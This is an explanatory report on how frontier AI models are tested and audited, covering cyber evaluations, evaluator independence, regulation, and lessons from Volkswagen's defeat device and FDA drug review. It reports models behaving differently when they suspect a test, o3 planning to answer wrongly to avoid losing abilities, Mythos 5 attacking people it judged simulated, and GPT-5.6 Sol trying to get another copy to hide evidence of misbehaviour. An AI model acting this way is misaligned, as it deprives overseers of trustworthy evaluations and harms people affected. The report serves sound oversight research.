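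DeepSeek's own assessment of the original R1, published in *Nature* the same month, was milder. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of an early version of GPT-4o, and reported that an additional risk-control system improved it. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because they concern different versions and CAISI's figure measures behavior under a jailbreak. But R1 is open-weight, so users can run it without the risk-control system, which makes CAISI's figure more relevant to misuse. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones, but other testers can check its results by downloading the same weights.

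### Claims of danger and claims of safety

Developers have reasons to exaggerate both a model's safety and its danger. Claiming that a model is safe helps the developer release it, sell it and avoid regulation. Claiming that it is dangerous can reduce sales if the developer then restricts access, and can oblige the developer to pay for stronger safeguards. But it also advertises the model's capabilities and may support rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

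In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a skeptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden."

Capability and safety claims also need different amounts of evidence. If a model breaks into a well-protected network in 12 out of 12 attempts, its true success rate in that setup is very probably above 78%. A dozen runs can confirm a dangerous ability, but it takes hundreds to show that a failure happens less than 1% of the time.

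### Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap both in finding software flaws and in exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each skill separately. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

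Some critics had found the two models about equally good. Epoch attributed this partly to some testers having used an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Scores on several benchmarks were also close to the maximum, which hid the difference.

Epoch found the claim about finding flaws harder to judge. Across 21 notable organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so the increase may partly reflect spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch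 thinks the model's advantage in this area is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

This review used existing evidence, so it inherited weaknesses in the original tests. Many of the scores came from developers' own documents, including a perfect score for Mythos Preview on a benchmark that Anthropic had created. Some benchmarks also gave a model one try at each task, while others gave it eight or sixteen. Epoch corrected for some faults. On ExploitGym, for instance, the benchmark's makers estimated that only 60 to 70% of the flaws could be fully exploited, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score.

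AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April. The model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and completed a simulated attack on a small company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that attack before, and AISI estimated it would take a person 20 hours. But Quinn reported that the network was weakly defended and that AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. AISI then built harder networks.

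### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI first said only that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. It then rated the model "Critical", and later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating. In December 2026, AISI published tests of both models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Earlier AISI networks contained a weak path for models to find. Zero Energy had stronger defenses and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no planted way in.

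| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI said these results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. The test is especially useful because AISI designed the network itself and ran the models without their hacking safeguards. A developer has little to gain from faking a poor result on someone else's test.

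Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the models a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The success rate could be lower from a normal starting position against active defenders. One part of OpenAI's definition of the threshold concerns many real-world systems, and a single simulated network is a small sample for judging that. The other part, attacking hardened targets given only a high-level goal, is closer to what AISI tested.

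Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware. Success rates rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, which Irregular calls "Elite". These results support a large jump in ability but suggest that Astra still fails against some real targets.

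None of this checks how well the public version's safeguards work, which takes separate evidence, such as OpenAI's own refusal tests.

### Models that suspect a test

Safety tests rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in real use. This is less certain if the model can tell the difference, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

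In the worst case, a model would behave well whenever it suspected a test. If such a model misbehaved in 5% of the situations it took to be real, and suspected a test in 96% of test runs, testers would see misbehavior in only 0.2% of their runs (4% of 5%). A clean record would also be much weaker evidence of safety. Out of 300 clean trials, the model would have been unsuspecting in only about 12, and 12 clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 20%.

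A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, and it may suspect an outsider's test as well as the developer's. If the developer and the outsider both report a misbehavior rate of 0.2%, their agreement shows only that the model behaves well in tests. An outsider can help by building scenarios that look more like real work, but the model may learn to recognize those too.

Mythos 5.2 may be far from this worst case, since a model can suspect it's being tested and behave no differently. Anthropic tried to measure how often this suspicion affects a model's choices. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored whether its awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found this in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026), a blogger on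 the forum LessWrong, objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the published safety rates.

Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

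XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in the follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the reason was better training or the models' awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

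Models may also underperform on capability tests on purpose. In one of OpenAI's scheming tests, o3 was led to believe that a high score would cause its developers to remove some of its abilities, and it planned to answer some questions wrongly. A high score is still good evidence of ability, because suspecting a test doesn't help a model solve a hard task. The problem mainly affects claims that a model is below a danger threshold, because those claims rely on low scores.

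Testers often learn that a model suspects it is being tested from the reasoning it writes before answering, but this reasoning may be becoming a less reliable source. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If a future model mentions tests in only 10% of its transcripts, it may suspect them less often than earlier models did, or it may write its suspicions down less often. Testers would probably need access to the model's internal states to tell which.

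## What makes a test independent of the developer

A developer can attach conditions when it gives outsiders close access to a closed model. For example, METR got a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards, but METR's report needed OpenAI's approval. So an outside body can choose, run and score a test and still depend on the developer for money, access or permission to publish.

### Five separate properties

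To judge how independent a test is, a reader needs to know who chose the tester, who paid, who chose the tests, who controlled access to the model and who decided what to publish. Different parties often fill these roles within a single test.

| Test | Who chose the tester | Who paid the tester | Who chose the tests | Who controlled access | Who decided on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on DeepSeek and Qwen models (2025) | METR | METR's donors | METR | Nobody, since the weights are public | METR |
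| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR and OpenAI | METR's donors | METR | OpenAI | METR, with OpenAI's approval |
| METR inside Anthropic (2026) | Anthropic and METR | METR's donors | METR | Anthropic | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Epoch AI on FrontierMath | Epoch | OpenAI, for most of the problems | Epoch | Each model's developer | Epoch |

METR had all five kinds of independence only in the first case. METR lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023 and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

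The choice of tester matters even if every tester is honest. Suppose a model has a flaw that each of four firms has a 30% chance of missing. A developer that hires one of them at random has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it could get a preliminary opinion from all four and then hire one that missed the flaw, its chance would be 76% (1 − 0.7⁴).

A developer that chooses the tests can leave out ones that would expose a known weakness. METR avoided this by using its own programming tasks and harness to test Sol, and the UK AI Security Institute did so by building its own network for GPT-6 Astra to attack.

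A developer that controls a tester's access often also controls what the tester can publish. A tester who buys API access can usually publish without asking the developer, but sees only the public version of the model. To see the model's private reasoning or internal incident reports, the tester normally has to sign a confidentiality agreement, which gives the developer some control over the report.

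### The terms of the GPT-5.6 Sol test

METR tested Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the staff would look for confidential information and not interfere with METR's conclusions about safety. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It was free to publish anything that relied only on public information.

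But the informal understanding did not limit OpenAI's legal rights. METR noted that OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR still called the arrangement an excellent step forward and thought it reasonable for a developer to check that a report did not accidentally reveal trade secrets.

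OpenAI's right of approval affected some findings more than others. Once Sol was on sale, METR could have rerun many of its programming tasks as an ordinary customer, so blocking those results might only have delayed them. But METR also learned from OpenAI about incidents during the model's internal use that no customer could have discovered independently, including attempts to have another copy of the model hide evidence of misbehavior.

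*Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that people should not think of METR as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude in 2023. METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, nobody formally expected its results to affect the release, and it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies still approved which non-public information METR could disclose, but METR could tell readers whether they had removed anything important to its conclusions. METR said they had not, except where the report noted otherwise.

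### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started doing this with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment and workspace. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

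According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov 2026, in Ukrainian), Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes. It kept a *redaction right*, which lets it require METR to remove material, but only in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged communications and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material.

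These terms are better than those for Sol, because Anthropic can't stop a report from appearing and METR can warn readers about what is missing. But three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described a broader right to redact. It says that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from that assessment, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended significantly on them. The assessment may have had separate terms, or the October categories may be wider in practice than they sound. Either way, METR's right to report on the redactions protects readers more than the promise of narrow categories does.

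Two critics quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* doubted the plan before it began. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warned that embedded auditors with a desk and a badge make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticize the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who also directs a consulting firm, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Amodei had said that Anthropic could not redact a finding just because it was unfavorable, but Edwards expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

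Chiodo also said that auditors need access to people more than documents, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Embedding evaluators at the company gives them that access, but it creates the friendships that worry Chiodo. An evaluator could reduce the problem by rotating staff or having colleagues who have never worked at the company review the conclusions.

Embedding evaluators in a company may also affect how its models behave. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found in August that models tended to answer more cautiously, and to reason longer and more critically, when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but a METR evaluator working through Anthropic's internal tools may appear to be an employee, so some tests should go through ordinary customer accounts.

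Anthropic compares METR's presence at the company to that of the resident examiners regulators place in large banks. But a bank can't send its examiners away, whereas no law obliges Anthropic to renew METR's invitation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should have no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part of that standard. Accenture, which Anthropic also names as an evaluator, is a harder case because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients.

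### What the rules require

Some rules require a developer only to disclose information, while others require a review of its work or new tests of the model.

| Rule | Status | Starting date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | January 2026 | Disclosure |
| European code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary | Published July 2025 | New outside tests, with exceptions |
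| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditors hired by December 31, 2026 | Review |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law | January 1, 2027 | Disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual review |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. When they release a model, they must also state how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing its catastrophic risks. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can probably comply by saying so.

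New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). The law gives outsiders more information, but no right to test the developers' models.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster ("Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI," July 2026). Audits are usually reviews rather than tests, so an auditor could approve a developer's procedures without running its model.

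The European code comes closest to requiring independent tests. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, which the European Union's AI Act treats as posing *systemic risk*. Developers that sign the code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to their own testing. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the AI Act's own duties apply to non-signatories too. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date the European Commission could start enforcing those duties with fines.

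Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord gave no dates, but the companies have since agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists these:

- by December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical safety controls
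- by January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

The accord calls for auditors to assess whether a developer's safeguards work, which they could do by reviewing the developer's evidence or by testing the safeguards themselves. The pledges remain voluntary, and auditors have no set date for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

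Congress might add rules on independent verification. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle that covers it along with transparency and whistleblower protections.

### Whether a paid auditor can be independent

If Illinois and the White House let developers choose their auditors, the developers will probably also pay them, as companies do for financial audits. Supporters of paid auditing cite that precedent. Investors rely on audited accounts even though the audited company pays for the audit, partly because an audit firm that approves false accounts risks lawsuits and the loss of other clients. To limit the conflict of interest, US law has also barred audit firms since 2002 from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit, and a public board has inspected the firms.

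Payment also makes it possible to employ more evaluators. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Apollo would benefit because it evaluates models itself, but the argument doesn't depend on Apollo's interest, since annual audits of every large developer would need far more trained people than donors now support.

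METR shows that donations can pay for a substantial organization. Its *Updates* page reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it also says that it uses significant amounts of free tokens that developers provide for their models.

Refusing developers' money removes one source of bias but does not make a tester neutral, because donors can have preferences too. METR describes losing control of AI as a serious danger, and its donors pay it to look for early warnings. That might make it quicker to believe evidence of danger than evidence of safety, though its judgment that Sol was not far ahead of other models does not seem alarmist.

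Strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared the auditors' readings with independent measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine airborne dust), but the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

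The researchers then changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned each one an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to recheck some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution.

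Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. The result is more worrying for AI, because a technician can measure a chimney's pollution again the next day, but an auditor who leans towards the client when judging whether a model is below a danger threshold may never be proved wrong.

### Licensing, pooled funding and assigned auditors

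Licensing addresses one part of the problem by limiting who can audit developers. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy services from one of them. The government would set the outcomes regulators must achieve and could withdraw a license. This would discourage lenient auditing if the government checked the auditors' work, but developers could still choose the most lenient license holder.

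Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might, for instance, approve controls it had helped design, or accept a scope too narrow to cover the major risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain customers from such rules, but the gaps in the accord are real, and disclosing relationships would take little effort.

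Under *pooled funding*, every large developer would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and the fund would pay the evaluators, so no developer could punish a harsh report by withholding the fee. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started an AI Safety Fund with several foundations, but it gives research grants and doesn't pay for audits. A tax-funded government institute is similarly protected from developers withholding fees, although governments have their own interests in how particular companies fare.

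With *assigned auditors*, a regulator or a lottery decides who audits each developer, so developers can't pick a lenient firm. This works best if there are many interchangeable auditors, as there may be for smoke measurements. Chiodo argues that an AI audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and few organizations could supply that. If only two or three teams qualify, the lottery changes little. A developer would also have to show its most valuable secrets to an organization it didn't choose, so the assigned teams would need strong security and would have to face legal penalties for leaks.

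None of these proposals gives an auditor the right to publish. A licensed auditor, paid from a pool and assigned by lottery, could still write a report that only the developer reads, so the rules would have to add that right separately.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of auditing and verifying. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Financial auditors check accounts against accounting standards, but AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra would rather companies published the evidence itself, so that researchers who disagree can argue about it and develop the standards auditors would need. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is in early talks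 with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

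## Self-testing and outside checks in car emissions and drug approval

Car makers and drug companies also test their own products, but they can't sell a new model or medicine until a regulator accepts the results. Regulators have checked such results for more than fifty years and have learned a good deal about how companies get around the checks. American regulators rerun some of the car makers' tests, while for drugs they mostly reanalyze the companies' data.

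### How a car gets its certificate in the United States

A manufacturer can't sell a new car in the United States without a *certificate of conformity* from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, it tests a representative vehicle, usually a prototype, and sends the EPA the results with a description of the design. The certificate covers only cars that match the description.

The test takes place on a *dynamometer*, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. A driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The main American schedule, FTP-75, simulates an 11.04-mile city trip with frequent stops and lasts 1,877 seconds. The schedule and the laboratory conditions are public, so any laboratory can repeat the test.

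EPA reruns about 15 to 20% of the manufacturers' tests in its own laboratory, according to the US government's page *How Vehicles Are Tested*. It picks some cars at random and others for reasons such as consumer complaints. If EPA doesn't retest a car and that configuration has failed before or has shown high emissions, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the manufacturer to run a second test.

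Emission controls can also wear out. An EPA rule (EPA, 1999) made certification simpler and cheaper and required manufacturers to test samples of cars already in use. EPA publishes the results and also tests some used cars in its own laboratory, usually one to seven years old. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reported that EPA's own tests of used cars covered only a few dozen vehicles a year.

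### Hyundai and Kia's fuel economy figures

A repeated test can confirm a wrong number if both sides use the same wrong input. To imitate a road, the rollers have to resist the wheels as much as the air, the tires and the drivetrain would. Engineers call this resistance the *road load*. The manufacturer measures it in a *coastdown test*, in which a driver brings the car to high speed on an outdoor track, shifts into neutral and lets it slow down. If the road load figure is too low, the car burns less fuel on the rollers than it would on the road.

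In 2012, after consumers complained about Hyundai's mileage, the EPA tested a Hyundai Elantra and got results that didn't match the company's. It also ran coastdown tests on production cars from many manufacturers and found that some Hyundai and Kia models had a higher road load than the companies had reported.

EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014) describes flaws in the companies' testing. They tested only in a temperature range where their cars coasted farther, prepared the tires to get the best results and sometimes relied mostly on runs with a tailwind. They also chose favorable results from a large number of runs instead of using the average. Choosing results this way favors lucky runs, as does reporting the best of several benchmark scores. If single runs have a standard deviation of about 2%, the lowest of 20 will typically be about 3.7% too low.

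EPA could find Hyundai's mistake because it measured the road load again. A laboratory that repeated the dynamometer test with Hyundai's road load would have made the same mistake.

The companies lowered the mileage ratings of most of their 2012 and 2013 models, usually by one or two miles per gallon. In 2014 they agreed to pay a $100 million penalty and give up emission credits worth more than $200 million, though they denied the violations in the consent decree (EPA, 2014). Until they fixed their procedures, they also had to run audits with a team that was independent of the original testers and had no access to the original data.

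In 2012, EPA said it audited 150 to 200 vehicles a year, or about 15% of the possible configurations. Even a small audit can catch an error that a company makes across its range. The settlement covered 13 test groups (families of similar cars). If each had a 15% chance of an audit, the chance that EPA would pick at least one was 1 − 0.85¹³, or 88%.

### How Volkswagen's software recognized a test

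EPA could not have caught Volkswagen's cheating by auditing its diesel cars on the official cycle, however many cars it picked. Changes that reduce a diesel engine's nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog, tend to produce more soot or use more fuel. A manufacturer can avoid these drawbacks on the road by reducing NOx only during the official test. American law bans *defeat devices*, which weaken emission controls in normal driving conditions, with a few exceptions such as starting the engine.

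Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, reconstructed Volkswagen's device from the code of the engine computer and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. The documents call the test mode the "acoustic condition". It worked like this:

1. When the engine starts, the software checks the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted ranges are so wide (−50 to 140 °C for the coolant) that almost every start qualifies, and the software turns on test mode.
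2. Once the car has passed a set speed, the software tracks the time and the distance traveled.
3. It compares the distance with seven pairs of upper and lower limits. Each pair follows the course of one or more official test cycles.
4. If the car goes outside a pair of limits even once, the software rules out that pair for the rest of the trip.
5. When it has ruled out all seven, it leaves test mode and weakens the emission controls.

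Later versions of the software had ten pairs of limits, and one pair was so loose that it matched ten known test cycles. For that pair and two others, the software also checked the steering. If the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees from center for over a second, the software ruled out a test, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

The device had to detect every test, which was easy because the test schedules were public. If it also classified an ordinary drive as a test, the car just ran clean for a while. General Motors had used a simpler signal in the early 1990s. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the company's Cadillacs switched to a fuel mixture that broke the carbon monoxide limit when the air conditioning was on.

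Any honest laboratory that ran the official test cycle on a rigged Volkswagen would have measured low emissions, and repeating the test would only have made that result more precise. An AI model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested creates a similar problem, even if nobody designed it to behave that way.

Contag and colleagues examined 926 versions of the software and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. They also found a different, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X. They found strong evidence that Bosch, which made the engine computers, had written both devices and that the car makers had then switched them on.

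### The road tests that exposed the difference

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, commissioned the study that led to Volkswagen's exposure. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia University engineers who did the work, engineers had found high NOx emissions from diesel cars on European roads, and ICCT wanted to test diesel cars sold in the United States to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. The project's award was $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

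In spring 2013, engineers fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on five routes in California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) compared the cars' NOx emissions with the American limit of 0.07 grams per mile, about 0.043 grams per kilometer.

| Car | NOx on the official cycle | NOx on the five road routes |
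|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 0.016 g/km, over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW with urea injection | not tested | at or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hilly roads |

The laboratory figures came from the California Air Resources Board's certification laboratory, where both Volkswagens easily passed the state regulator's tests. On the road, the one with the NOx trap emitted about 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometer as it had in the laboratory.

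Some gap between laboratory and road results is normal, because real trips include hills and traffic. But the engineers could rule out several ordinary explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. The engines were warm on the road, whereas the official cycle includes a cold start, which usually raises NOx. The portable instruments had also been compared with the laboratory's. The BMW's results showed that a diesel car could meet the limit in ordinary driving.

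The Volkswagen with urea injection averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State, but it stayed below the limit when it cruised at a steady 120 km/h on flat ground. It might therefore have passed a short highway test. Thompson and colleagues didn't accuse anyone of cheating and said their conclusions applied only to the three cars.

Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and offered a voluntary recall in December 2014. California's engineers then tested repaired cars and still found too much NOx, according to EPA's notice of violation. Volkswagen explained the real cause only after regulators made clear they wouldn't certify its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. It admitted using a defeat device on September 3, 2015, almost 16 months after the West Virginia report and about seven years after the first of these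 cars went on sale. Neither the manufacturers' tests of used cars nor EPA's own had indicated a problem, according to Yacobucci.

Later that month, EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks. One way to screen is to change the official test slightly and see whether emissions jump, because emissions from a car without a defeat device should change gradually. ICCT (2019) described tests of two cars whose emissions rose sharply after small changes in the surrounding temperature. Changes in the length of the test and in how the testers prepared the car also affected the emission controls.

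### Type approval in Europe

In the European Union, a manufacturer applies for *type approval* to the national authority of any member country, and the approval is valid in all of them. The authority relies on *technical services*, testing companies that run the official tests or watch the manufacturer run them. The manufacturer pays the technical service and can choose both the country and the testing company, so it has some of the leverage that Gujarat's factories had over their auditors.

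This meant that an outsider witnessed the official test, but Yacobucci points out that the European system didn't uncover Volkswagen's device either. Watching a car pass a laboratory test reveals as little about its emissions on the road as reading the results does. Europe also did much less than the United States to check cars after they were sold.

The American and European systems banned defeat devices in similar terms, but their enforcement also differed. According to ICCT (2016), American manufacturers must give EPA a list of every auxiliary device that affects emission controls, with a justification for each. The European rules differed on disclosure and on penalties for failing to disclose.

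European officials had known for years that the official test was a poor predictor of emissions on the road. Researchers at the EU's Joint Research Centre had found that diesel cars emitted on average 4 to 7 times the NOx limit on certain routes. By 2014 a working group was preparing an on-road test. Most of the organizations that supplied European data for ICCT (2014), a study of 15 diesel cars, belonged to that group.

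Since 2017, new models have had to pass the Real Driving Emissions test, in which portable instruments measure a car's emissions on public roads. The EU at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit in this test and later reduced this to 1.43 times. Since September 2020, another regulation has let the European Commission test cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. It also requires national governments to check a minimum number of cars already on the market.

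Older cars remain a problem. After the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what counts as a defeat device, ICCT reexamined test data on diesel cars from before 2017 and set emission thresholds above which a car was likely to have a banned device.

### How the FDA reviews a drug company's trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally leaves trials of new drugs to the *sponsor*, usually the company that wants to sell the drug. The sponsor designs the trials, pays the doctors who run them and analyzes the results.

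Before giving a new drug to people, the sponsor sends the FDA its plan, called the *protocol*. The FDA has 30 days to object and can halt a trial later if it finds a serious problem. The protocol for a trial meant to support approval specifies the method of analysis and the *primary outcome*, the measurement used to judge whether the drug worked. When the sponsor applies for approval, it must report the results using that method and submit each patient's data. FDA statisticians then analyze the data themselves.

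Reanalyzing the submitted data can't reveal that a doctor invented a patient, so FDA inspectors also visit a small share of the hospitals and clinics that run trials and compare the data with patients' records. In 2007 the US health department's inspector general estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005.

The FDA reviews the sponsor's trial and doesn't test the drug on new patients. Repeating a large trial would take years and would give a placebo to more sick people. The trial's design also limits the sponsor's ability to skew the results. A random draw decides who gets the drug, and in most trials of this kind neither the patients nor their doctors know who received it.

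The FDA can also refuse approval, demand another trial and bar a dishonest doctor from research. It has traditionally asked for two convincing trials, so the sponsor often has to replicate its own result with different patients.

The European Medicines Agency has long relied more on the sponsor's study reports. It could ask questions, request new analyses and call for inspections, but it didn't routinely receive individual patient data. In September 2022 it began a pilot project to test whether it should. Europe at one point went further than the United States on publication. In 2016 the agency started publishing companies' study reports, while the FDA mainly publishes its own reviews.

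### Antidepressant trials in the journals and at the FDA

The FDA's files give researchers a rare chance to compare what companies reported to a regulator with what they published. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues (2008) obtained FDA reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They searched for a journal article on each trial and asked the companies about trials for which they found none.

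| FDA's judgment of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable (12) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative (24) | 5 | 3 | 16 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) were presented as positive. The FDA judged 38 of all 74 trials (51%) to be positive.

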